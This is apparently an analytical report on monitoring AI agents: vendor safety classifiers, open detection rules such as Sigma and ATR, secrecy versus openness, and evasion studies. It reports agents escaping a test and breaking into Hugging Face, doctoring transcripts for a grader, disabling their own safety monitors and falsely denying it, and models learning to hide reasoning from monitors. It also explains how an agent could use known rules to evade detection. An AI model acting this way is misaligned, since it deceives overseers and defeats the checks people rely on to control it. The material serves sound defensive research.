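The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 changed repeatedly in their first three months. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is available to the public. When Fable's classifiers detect a risky query, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June 9 launch announcement, explains that the company set the safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests.

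By July 1, Anthropic had added a classifier against a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. The classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that another update, on August 7, cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The company had clearly been diverting many harmless questions, such as requests to interpret lab results, and it could correct this without anyone having to install an update.

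False positives remain a problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on September 1, acknowledges that the classifiers will still block some harmless uses. The new model was better at hacking, so Anthropic kept a wider safety margin while it worked on the classifiers. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points to a footnote in Anthropic's results. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than the less restricted Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

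Anthropic considers the trade worthwhile. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) says the safeguards made it possible to offer Fable to all users, while organisations doing security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Vendors can also hide changes from customers. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic planned to limit the model's help with developing frontier AI by altering some queries and steering the model without telling the user. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the company reversed the decision within 48 hours after strong criticism. The critics knew about the plan because Anthropic had announced it in the system card. Without that disclosure, users would have found it very hard to tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary bad one.

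### Making attacks harder to prepare

Builders' fourth premise is that secrecy makes an attack harder to prepare. Someone with a copy of a classifier can privately test ways to disguise an attack until one works. Without a copy, they have to send each attempt to the vendor's service, where the vendor may log it and close their account. They can still learn a good deal from these attempts.

Bounty participants who broke the older design on all eight questions reported an average of 27 hours' work. The only comparable jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The single high-risk vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, although it didn't work on every question. But all of these classifiers were closed, so the results can't show how much of the effort was due to secrecy and how much to better training. A fair test would give a second group of attackers a copy of the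 same classifier.

Anthropic has also made public how the cascade works and how much weight the probe receives. It withholds only the trained parameters and the exact thresholds, which an attacker would need to run a copy.

### Monitors that use the model's internal activity

Another argument for vendor monitoring doesn't depend on secrecy. Only someone who can run a model's parameters can inspect its activations. For a closed model, that normally means the vendor, so an outside company can monitor what an agent writes and does but can't probe its activations.

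This access is becoming more valuable as models' written reasoning shows less of what they are doing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

An incident in July 2026 shows both the value and the weakness of monitoring written reasoning. OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That monitor wasn't running at the time. The agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts because they believed a grader would read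 them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it checked.

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, are trying to get around this by translating activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

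In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it in its output. A monitor that read only the output would have missed these cases. However, the method's training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

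Anthropic already runs some interpretability-based monitors in production, but Lindsey concedes that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain models completely to solving practical problems (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

Developers respond to such weaknesses by adding layers of safeguards. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), a survey of developers' practices, covers monitoring, training data filtering, safety training, access controls, and pre-release testing. A classifier in a layered system can miss some attacks and still be useful if other layers catch them.

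### What outsiders can check

The main objection to private classifiers is that customers and the public have to trust the vendor's account of how well the classifiers work. Vendors can point to several kinds of outside evidence, some more informative than others.

System cards are the most detailed regular source of information about vendors' internal monitoring. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 discloses that internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely starting other agents with those checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic reported a similar rate for Claude Opus 5. Disclosing them suggests that the card is more than publicity. But the rate includes only cases the monitor caught, and the same card describes Mythos 5.1 as unusually good at completing hidden side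 tasks without detection. Anthropic also ran most of the card's tests itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives more detail on how the company monitors its own use of its models and tests those monitors, but the public version is redacted.

Customers can run their own tests, with some difficulty. One outside tester put harmless academic questions to Fable 5 and counted how many its classifier blocked. seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* warns that the results are a snapshot, because Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model. The safeguards also complicate ordinary benchmarks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards had handed responses to Opus 4.8. Such tests can find unnecessary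 blocking but reveal little about missed attacks.

Bug bounties pay people to look for missed attacks, and those people have no reason to flatter the vendor. But the vendor still chooses the questions, the rules and what to publish. Automation may also be making bounties a weaker test. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a system that could find at least as many serious jailbreaks as all of its hundreds of bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal in October, after comparing the system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. The system helps Anthropic find weaknesses before attackers do, but it also makes surviving a bounty weaker evidence that a classifier can stop attackers who have similar tools.

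Government institutes have the expertise to test vendors' classifiers and don't sell a competing product. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, for attacking various versions of their system. The acknowledgement shows that the tests took place, but a customer would need the results to judge the classifier. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with effectiveness and limits that are poorly understood.

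Evaluators who work inside a company can see much more. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. They still couldn't run queries on the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose a more regular arrangement. Independent evaluators would work inside a developer and test specific claims, for example that monitors cover every internal use of agents, that they would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control, and that the monitors themselves are trustworthy. Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, has announced a pilot with OpenAI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to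 admit evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If they can publish what they find, this would come closest to answering the objection without releasing the classifiers.

So far, developers have mostly decided for themselves how much to let outsiders see. Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must examine whether the developer has met its obligations under the law and assess its internal controls for meeting them (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also sets requirements for auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

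One of those obligations is to follow a published safety framework that the developer writes itself. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company runs the monitors it promised and reviews them on schedule, without measuring how many attacks they miss. The audits will reveal more about classifiers if the frameworks are specific. For example, an auditor would have a number to check if the developer committed to a certain recall on a certain test rather than to "appropriate monitoring." The audits also apply only to large frontier developers, so a security company that sells a closed agent monitor but doesn't train frontier models would not need one.

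## Whether publishing rules helps attackers more than defenders

Publishing a detection rule gives attackers a copy to practise on. Vendors keep their classifiers closed partly to prevent this. Cryptographers faced a similar choice long before computers and settled on openness. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher must not require secrecy and that an enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble, according to the rough translation in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous* (Bellovin and Bush, 2002). Under what people now call Kerckhoffs's principle, only the key stays secret, and users can change this short value whenever they like.

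### Cipher or key?

The principle allows secrets but limits which ones people should rely on. *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than algorithms. People can use different keys in different places and at different times, so a stolen key does limited damage. They can also choose keys at random and then calculate how much work an attacker would need to guess one, a calculation nobody can make for an algorithm. Guessing a random 128-bit key, for example, takes up to 2^128 attempts.

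A detection rule makes a poor secret by both tests. The certutil rule is identical wherever it runs, and its author chose conditions that describe the attack, so an experienced attacker could guess much of it. Many people also have access to a popular rule. Schneier points out in *The Non-Security of Secrecy* that once a secret gets out, nobody can make it secret again.

A detection rule also differs from a good cipher, which stays strong after publication because the key is still unknown. Anyone with the text of a Sigma rule can work out whether a given log record will match. They can also read the rule's exclusions, and Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that a process without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions based on file paths. A rule therefore loses some of its value when attackers know it, as a key does, but it is as hard to change as a cipher.

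An organisation's own setup is the closest thing it has to a secret key. The setup consists of which rules the organisation runs, what its machines log and what it has changed locally. These details vary between organisations, and an attacker who reads SigmaHQ's repository still has to guess them. Guessing is easy if the organisation runs the public collection unchanged.

### Anderson's equivalence argument

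There is a similar debate about open-source software. Supporters say that many readers will find the bugs, and critics reply that some of those readers are attackers. Ross Anderson's 2002 paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* argues that under ideal conditions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

His argument uses a model of how software becomes more reliable as people test it. Each bug has a rate ε, the average number of failures it would cause per hour of testing. Testers find the bug when it first causes a failure, and programmers remove it, so the chance that it survives t hours of testing is e^(−εt). Frequent bugs disappear early and rare ones linger. Under certain assumptions, the density of bugs with rate ε is about k/ε, where k is a constant that reflects the quality of the code. Adding up the failures from all the bugs that remain after t hours gives

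E(t) = ∫ ε × (k/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = k/t

The time to the next failure therefore grows in proportion to the testing so far. If k is 1, software tested for 10,000 hours will run for about another 10,000 hours before it fails.

Suppose the vendor withholds the source code, which makes every bug λ times as hard to find. Anderson later cited an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. If it is 5, then 10,000 hours of testing without the source achieve only as much as 2,000 hours with it. An attacker with the source would find a hole in about 2,000 hours, but the attacker doesn't have it either and needs five times as long, or 10,000 hours again.

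Secrecy would help if defenders could test with the source code and attackers couldn't. The attacker in the same example would then need 50,000 hours. Anderson expected this advantage to disappear quickly in commercial software, because tens of thousands of outside testers do far more work than a few dozen employees. A company with a closed classifier may keep the advantage, because its staff can test with full access to the parameters, and Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks already matches the output of hundreds of bounty participants.

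The equivalence depends on assumptions that Anderson sets out in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. The system must have many bugs, the bugs must be independent, people must find them at random, and somebody must fix each bug as soon as it turns up. Anderson didn't think real systems meet these conditions. He compares his result to an economic theorem that different kinds of auction raise the same revenue under ideal conditions. When European governments auctioned mobile phone licences, small differences in the rules led to enormous differences in revenue, but the theorem still helps people work out where to look for the cause.

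For a detection rule, the equivalent of a bug is a harmful variant that the rule misses. The assumption that flaws are fixed promptly fails worst here, because users notice when software crashes and some report it, but they see no sign of a missed attack. Thousands of organisations could run a Sigma rule for years, testing it daily for false alarms but almost never for misses. Attackers benefit fully as soon as they read the rule, while defenders benefit only if somebody deliberately looks for variants, reports them, and gets a correction into everyone's SIEM.

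Attackers don't search at random either. Anderson compares them to Wild West bandits, who can gather to attack any bank on the frontier while the sheriff's men must defend every bank. He gives an extreme case in which a system has a million bugs, each of which would cause one failure in a billion hours. An attacker will find a bug in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about a thousand bugs, but there is only a 0.1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. A written rule could resemble this case if an attack has many equivalent forms.

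Some other departures from the ideal favour openness. Anderson's group had long dealt with security vendors who kept quiet about bugs until publicity forced them to act. He also describes the processors that banks used to protect cash machine PINs, which few people outside the payment industry took any interest in for years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. A closed classifier that few outsiders have seriously attacked could fail just as suddenly.

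### Hidden pits and hidden cameras

In 2004, the law professor Peter Swire proposed a model to explain why armies hide their defences while cryptographers publish theirs. The model, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, considers how much publication helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Swire named the four combinations of high and low help after the settings where they are typical.

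| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Supporters of open source assume that attackers learn little or nothing new from publication, and that it improves the design and spreads good defences to others. Swire thought at least one of these assumptions often fails in practice. Public detection rules probably belong under information sharing, because attackers can learn from them what to avoid and thousands of security teams can learn what to look for.

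How much publishing rules helps defenders depends a lot on how they are organised. Swire concluded that publication does more good when a defence has many independent users, when information can't be sent to the friendly users alone, and when no chain of command can install the defence for them. Sigma's users fit this description well. A vendor that runs a classifier on its own servers is more like an army, because it can deploy a new defence everywhere without explaining it to anyone. On Swire's model, both those who publish rules and those who keep classifiers private may have chosen sensibly for their circumstances.

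Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), compares most computer defences to a pit that a homeowner digs in a path and covers with leaves. The pit works well against the first trespasser, but the trespasser's friends then know where it is and walk around it. Attackers can similarly test most computer defences repeatedly with little effort, see what happened and tell each other. A trespasser can walk past a hidden camera many times, however, without learning that it exists. Swire therefore thought that openness suited firewalls and packaged software but might not suit intrusion detection, although he accepted that there could be other reasons for openness there. At the time, Snort, an intrusion detection system with public rules, was already two years old.

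Some agent monitors silently alert an analyst, while others visibly block the action. A Sigma rule that puts an alert in an analyst's queue is silent, and publishing it shows attackers what it detects. Auto mode's classifier blocks the action and tells the agent why, so attackers can learn from it even if the model is secret. By Swire's argument, secrecy should matter most for silent alerts and least for visible blocking. Current practice is often the reverse, with public rules for alerts and closed models for blocking. Vendors also have silent monitors, such as Anthropic's searches of its traffic for misuse, and their case for secrecy is strongest for these.

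This all depends on how much attackers learn from each attempt. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, objects that defenders will struggle to estimate this and will make bad decisions if their estimate is too low. Swire agreed that the estimate was often hard to make, but replied that surveillance was the one clear area where everything depends on secrecy. Shostack also points out that attackers trade information in an underground market whose quality outsiders can't easily judge. If attackers already exchange ways around a popular rule, publishing it helps them less than it seems to.

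### Evading public Sigma rules

Uetz and colleagues tested whether a skilled person who can read a detection rule can evade it. They used every Sigma rule for program launches on Windows in the public repository on February 4, 2021, or 292 of the 707 rules. They read each rule and its references, carried out the suspicious action on a Windows 10 machine and checked that the rule fired. They then looked for another command that had exactly the same effect but didn't trigger the rule. An evasion didn't count if it triggered a different Sigma rule that the original command had not.

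| Result | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully evaded | 110 | 38% |
| Partly evaded (at least one of the rule's alternatives, but not all) | 19 | 7% |
| Evasion possible but not confirmed | 51 | 17% |
| Broken | 12 | 4% |
| No evasion found | 100 | 34% |

The team fully or partly evaded 44% of the rules. The true share is probably higher, because 51 cases remained unconfirmed. For these, the team either lacked the target software (mostly malware) or would have needed too much work for a full analysis. Excluding those cases and the broken rules, the team evaded 129 of 229 rules, or 56%.

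A few simple kinds of change were enough to evade all 129 rules. This clearly violates Anderson's assumption that bugs are independent. An attacker who learns one of these changes can try it on many other rules, including ones they have never read.

Publishing the rules also helped researchers find the 12 broken ones. These rules failed to detect what they were meant to detect, and organisations could have gone on relying on them without knowing it. Uetz and colleagues found the faults by reading the rules, which is also how they found ways around them. They sent corrections for the broken rules that nobody had yet fixed or removed, and their feedback led to repairs in four rules. A customer of a closed feed would have had a much harder time finding either the faults or the ways around the rules.

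The 44% figure doesn't measure the harm done by publishing. The researchers had the text of every rule and didn't ask anyone to attempt the same evasions without it, so the study can't separate the effect of reading the rules from the effect of knowing Windows well. They also found no reliable data on how often real attackers evade SIEM rules. A real intruder would usually have to take many steps, and evading a rule at one step doesn't hide the others. However, the evasions took no unusual skill, and an attacker who correctly assumes that a company uses Sigma can prepare them in private.

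Uetz and colleagues weren't surprised by their results, which they attribute to an intrinsic weakness of signatures rather than to Sigma. A rule's author usually has one concrete attack in mind and can't anticipate every variation, and a pattern that covered them all would be too complicated or take too long to run. The researchers conclude that nobody could realistically fix the affected rules against every variant. This weakens the argument that outside readers will correct an open rule, since corrections can reduce misses but not eliminate them. It also weakens the argument for secrecy, because a hidden rule has the same gaps and people can evade it by accident.

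### Training a classifier on the rules

The researchers released an open-source classifier called AMIDES to catch the variants. They had noticed that an analyst can often recognise the original attack from an evasion in the logs. The logging takes place just before or after Windows runs the command, and by then most obfuscation has to be undone.

AMIDES extracts the strings that each Sigma rule matches in a command, leaving out those in exclusions. It also collects commands that people and programs ran during ordinary work, as recorded in the organisation's own logs. It splits the strings and commands into words, drops long numbers and other one-off identifiers, and gives rare words more weight than common ones. It then trains a support vector machine, a standard method for finding a boundary between two groups of examples. If a new command falls on the same side as the rules, AMIDES raises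 an alert even if no rule matches it. The ordinary rules still run alongside AMIDES, so the organisation keeps every detection it already had.

An alert from a trained model often gives an analyst little information. AMIDES therefore adds a classifier for each rule and uses these classifiers to list the ten rules that the command most resembles. The evaded rule was first on the list for 63% of the evasions AMIDES caught, and in the top ten for 95%. The list is an estimate, so it is less dependable than the text of a rule that matched, but it gives the analyst a starting point.

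The team had four weeks of logs, covering about 155 million program starts, from an organisation with more than 50,000 users. They trained AMIDES on the first two weeks and tested it on the other two, along with 512 evasions they had produced separately in a test environment. At its default setting, AMIDES caught 358 of the evasions, or 70%, and raised no false alerts on more than 74 million harmless events.

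The absence of false alerts is impressive, but the data made it easier to achieve. All of the machines ran a remote-controlled browser and related programs such as PDF viewers, and only 266 different program names appeared in the four weeks. Software developers' computers and AI agents with shell access would produce much more varied commands. The result is also sensitive to the threshold. Raising recall from 70% to 75% would catch 26 more evasions over the two weeks, but it would produce about nine false alerts for every correct one, or roughly 250 false alerts a day.

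Undetected attacks in the training logs are another risk, because AMIDES would learn to classify them as harmless. When the researchers mixed up to 30% of their evasions into the training data, performance fell significantly, though AMIDES still caught many of the rest. AMIDES also can't detect an entirely new kind of attack, because it looks for commands that resemble an existing rule.

The team trained another version on log records of the original attacks, which they had produced by hand, and that version performed almost identically to the one trained on the rules. The rules were therefore about as useful for training as examples of the attacks, and SigmaHQ's contributors had already written them. This means defenders can use published rules as training data, a benefit that neither Anderson nor Swire considered. Attackers can train on the rules too, but they don't have the target's logs.

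Those private logs bring AMIDES fairly close to Kerckhoffs's arrangement. The code and rules are public, but the exact boundary depends on the organisation's private data. The boundary differs between organisations, and retraining took 42 minutes on one server. However, the boundary isn't chosen at random, so nobody can calculate how hard it would be to guess. Uetz and colleagues expect that evading AMIDES itself would be difficult because an attacker would have only one chance to avoid an alert, but they left the question for future work.

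### What secrecy buys

Published research shows that attackers can also get past closed antivirus signatures and closed AI classifiers. They can probe a detector repeatedly and learn enough from its verdicts to evade it without ever seeing its contents.

Secrecy can still delay attackers. Swire's interviews with network security experts suggested that knowledge of a new attack often spreads surprisingly slowly, and that many attackers follow somebody else's instructions and get stuck when a step fails. He therefore thought obscurity had practical but limited value, for example while a vendor prepares a fix. Delayed release of new rules relies on the same idea. The delay is probably shorter now than in 2001, because an AI model can often work out why a step failed. Models can also search a large rule collection for gaps. Uetz and colleagues did this by hand and had to limit their search to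 one type of rule because of the effort involved. Maintainers can also use models to find gaps, but attackers can exploit the ones they find without waiting for anyone to install an update.

Secrecy also makes an attack take more effort, which in Anderson's terms increases λ for the attacker. The bounties on the Constitutional Classifiers can't measure the size of this increase, because no participant had a copy of the classifiers to work with.

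The most distinctive benefit of secrecy is that the vendor may notice probing, because attackers without a copy have to send every attempt to the vendor. If the vendor has a 1% chance of noticing each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that n attempts all go unnoticed is 0.99^n, which is about 90% for 10 attempts and 5% for 300. The advantage disappears if nobody acts on the warnings, and it shrinks if the attacker can spread the attempts over many accounts. In *Security By Obscurity*, mikejuk describes a paper by Dusko Pavlovic that recommends combining obscurity with reacting to probing.

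Auto mode's limit on refusals has a similar effect, because it passes control to a person instead of letting an agent try variations indefinitely. Anthropic can let users read the policy partly because limits like this don't depend on secrecy. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, sensibly argues that security through obscurity often works, but that vendors and operators shouldn't depend on it as their main protection.

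### When the agent knows the detector

The public rules used to monitor an AI agent may have been in its training data. Language models are trained on large amounts of public text and code, which for many models probably include Sigma rules and articles about how attackers evade them. An operator can't easily remove an old public rule from a model's training, though they can keep a new private rule from the agent.

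This knowledge isn't always harmful. Most of the misbehaviour that Anthropic describes comes from overeager or mistaken agents, and such an agent can learn what the operator doesn't want by reading a rule against deleting shared storage. But an agent that pursues a goal of its own can use the same rule to avoid detection. The conditions under which Swire says secrecy fails fit this kind of agent well. It can make many attempts, and it sees at once whether an action went through. If developers later train on its sessions, every copy of the next model may learn from them.

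A model can also learn a detector's weaknesses without reading anything about it, if developers use the detector in training. If every alert lowers the model's score, the model can improve its score by misbehaving less or by misbehaving in ways the detector misses, and training rewards both equally. In OpenAI's 2025 experiments, penalising bad thoughts mostly taught models to hide them.

In Swire's terms, training a model against a detector is a repeated attack in which the attacker remembers every result. Keeping the detector's contents secret provides no protection, because the model can learn to evade it from the verdicts alone. Keeping the detector out of training altogether does help. This gives private detectors an advantage over public rules, because the owner of a private detector can reserve it for monitoring, whereas someone who publishes a rule cannot control which developers train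 against it.

Some agents have got past their monitors more simply, by disabling them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports two cases from OpenAI's internal coding work, which the company described in October 2026. On October 3, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. It had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

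OpenAI couldn't determine whether the two agents had followed their instructions too zealously or had some tendency to evade monitoring. The company didn't consider the incidents its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The false denial is hard to explain as excess zeal, though it is only one case.

An agent with permission to change the software that a monitor depends on could switch the monitor off without knowing what it detects. It could therefore disable a secret classifier as easily as a public rule. Operators can guard against this by running the monitor where the agent lacks that permission, and by raising an alert whenever the monitor stops reporting.

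## What written rules can and cannot recognise in an agent's behaviour

A written rule can recognise harm only if somebody has described that harm in advance, in terms of text or log fields that software can check. ATR offers the best public evidence on how well such rules work on text, because the project publishes its recall on 18 test sets, including two where its rules catch nothing.

### ATR's recall by test set

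Help Net Security reported results when ATR had more than 400 rules. ATR's README gives newer results from June 16, 2026, when ATR had 652 rules. Two of the test sets come from garak, NVIDIA's free tool for finding weaknesses in language models.

| Test set | Contents | Samples | Earlier recall | June 2026 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak, in the wild | Jailbreaks people have used online | 650 | 98.0% | 97.2% |
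| garak, full | 23 families of attack | 3,475 | 38.5% | 38.3% |
| HackAPrompt | Entries in a prompt injection contest | 4,780 | 66.0% | 69.6% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 520 | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 400 | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| JailbreakBench | Harmful requests | 100 | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| PromptBench | Reworded attacks | 3,280 | 0% | 0% |
| PromptInject | Reworded attacks | 1,080 | 0% | 0% |

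People copy jailbreaks from one another, so the same phrases recur in the in-the-wild set, and a fixed pattern can match them. The rule writers had probably also seen some of the set. According to the README, detection fell from 98.0% to 97.2%, or by about five of the 650 samples, because the project withdrew a single rule, which covered a garak variant of a well-known jailbreak. The 97.2% therefore partly measures how well the rules describe examples the rule writers already had. The full garak set is harder because it includes encoded text and unusual characters, some of which the project deliberately leaves to other defences.

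AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench test whether a model refuses harmful requests, such as for bomb-making instructions. None of these requests is an attempt to take over an agent, and a harmful question in plain words contains no stock phrase for a rule to match. Low recall on these benchmarks is therefore not evidence that ATR fails at its main purpose, but operators worried about users making harmful requests will need another safeguard.

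One result doesn't fit this explanation. ATR flags 99.1% of 4,957 samples from an Anthropic collection in which people try to get harmful answers out of a model, often by simply asking. The rules may be matching some feature of the transcripts' layout. We can't tell from the score, because the set contains no harmless conversations, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%.

The zeros on PromptBench and PromptInject matter more for agents. The README describes both as sets of paraphrased attacks. ATR's sample rule matches an order to ignore previous instructions, with or without the word "all". It doesn't match the same order in other words, which can have the same effect on a model. The project's website attributes an earlier recall of 61.2% on another set of prompt injections to paraphrases and attacks in other languages (*Data, benchmarks, and honest limitations*).

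Snort's rules share this weakness, but their exactness also keeps false alarms low, as Stack Overflow's *When the sensor starts thinking* (2026) explains. In March 2024, Talos added SnortML, a trained model that runs inside Snort alongside the rules.

### What the false positive rates mean

Most of ATR's test sets contain only attacks, so any alert on them counts as correct. The README lists a false positive rate of zero for these sets but explains that the rate is undefined. It also lists a precision of 100% for PromptBench, where the rules raised no alerts.

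ATR's false positive rate, measured on a separate collection of about 65,000 harmless samples, is about 9% for the default `hunt` lane and 0.24% for `enforce`. The June recall figures come from `hunt`, so the corresponding false positive rate is about 9%. The project says `enforce` catches fewer attacks but doesn't list its recall on each set. If an organisation's agents took 100,000 harmless actions a day similar to those samples, `hunt` would raise about 9,000 false alerts a day and `enforce` about 240.

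These rates also depend heavily on the text. In the `hunt` lane, ATR flagged the harmless samples more than four times as often as AdvBench's harmful requests. The harmless samples may be longer, which would give the 652 rules more text to match by accident. On a public set of 850 texts, some attacks and some harmless, the same lane had a recall of 63.6% and a false positive rate of 0.25%, which would be consistent with a single false alert. An operator would have to measure these rates on its own traffic.

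In ATR's largest test, in April 2026, an older version scanned 96,096 real agent skills and flagged 1.35% of them. The project confirmed 751 of the roughly 1,300 flagged skills as malware, which gives a precision of at least 57.7%. Nobody has checked the roughly 95,000 skills that weren't flagged, so the number of malicious skills the rules missed is unknown.

### How every rule can pass while the set fails

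Every rule in these evaluations had passed its own tests, as Help Net Security reported, but the tests and the evaluations measure different things. Let A be all the attacks in a test set and M₁ to Mₙ the attacks that each of n rules matches. The recall of the whole collection is then

recall = |A ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ … ∪ Mₙ)| / |A|

A rule's own tests show only that it matches a few examples its author chose and ignores a few harmless ones. They don't show how many other attacks it matches, or what share of all possible attacks the rules match together. Suppose people could word an attack in 10,000 ways, and each of 100 rules matched a different 20 of them. Every rule could pass five tests, for 500 passes and no failures, but the collection would have a recall of only 20%. Any overlap between the rules would make it lower.

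Adding many more rules can improve detection only slightly. Between the two rounds of results, ATR grew by up to 250 rules. Recall on HackAPrompt rose by 3.6 percentage points, or about 170 attacks, and recall on the full garak set barely changed. Many of the new rules may cover things these sets don't contain, such as flaws in particular products, but none of the new rules matched any of the 4,360 samples in PromptBench and PromptInject.

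People who scan agent skills with written patterns have reached similar conclusions. *MalSkills* (2026) says that predefined patterns can't cover every kind of malicious behaviour. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) began with 115,209 public rules and kept 58,674 after removing duplicates and unusable ones. It treats a match only as supporting evidence.

### Comparing rules with classifiers

There is no fair published comparison between ATR and the closed classifiers that AI companies run. The nearest results come from different tests:

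| Detector | Attacks or other harmful cases | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATR, `hunt` lane | HackAPrompt | 69.6% | About 9%, on separate harmless samples |
| ATR, `hunt` lane | Public set of 850 texts | 63.6% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, open classifier | Prompt injections in AgentDojo | 54% | 10% |
| Claude Code's auto mode, closed classifier | 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 83% | 0.4%, on real tool calls |
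| AMIDES, open classifier | 512 commands that evade Sigma rules | 70% | No false alerts in 74 million events |

The detectors can't be ranked fairly from this table, because the results come from different kinds of cases. HackAPrompt contestants typed their attacks directly into a model, AgentDojo hides attacks in material that an agent reads, and the auto mode cases involved no attacker. Llama Guard 3 is also a poor stand-in for a classifier trained on prompt injection, because it was built for content moderation.

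The detectors also flag material at very different rates. Anthropic usually sets its weapons classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations, while ATR's default lane flags 9% of its harmless samples. Almost any detector can raise its recall by flagging more. A fair test would set both to the same false positive rate on the same harmless material, then compare their recall on attacks that neither side's developers had seen.

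Uetz and colleagues came closest to comparing written rules with a trained model when they tested AMIDES on log records from the same kind of system that Sigma rules monitor. But they built their 512 commands to get past the rules, so the rules would have scored close to zero however good they were in general. The experiment therefore can't show whether the rules or the trained model would catch more of an ordinary mixture of attacks.

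The evidence on reworded text favours classifiers. Anthropic's best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks by people whose attempts were not in its training data, whereas ATR's rules matched none of the paraphrases they were tested on. The two results concern different kinds of harm, so the size of the gap is unknown, but a fair test is unlikely to reverse it.

Better tests may come from the security industry. *Evaluating prompt injection datasets*, by HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security products, calls fixed public datasets a helpful starting point but warns of their limitations. For example, developers can write rules or train models to fit a public set, as may have happened with ATR and garak. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization's June 2026 draft, *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products*, defines false positives to include alerts on legitimate agent activity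 as well as on harmless text. Including activity matters because an agent can do damage without reading or writing any suspicious text.

### Rules about the order of steps

An operator may allow an agent to read a password file and to send data to an outside server, since the agent may need to do both. But if it sends data right after reading the passwords, that could be theft. A standard Sigma rule checks each log record separately, so it would have to flag one of these actions every time or let both through.

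Written rules can use more than one record, as Sigma's correlation rules do. The security company Elastic publishes a rule that combines alerts with records of program starts to identify alerts from AI tools or programs they launched. Cisco's Project Quarry, released in October 2026, goes further by applying each rule to a whole agent session. Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA* describes it as a free Python framework that checks the order of messages, tool calls and their results.

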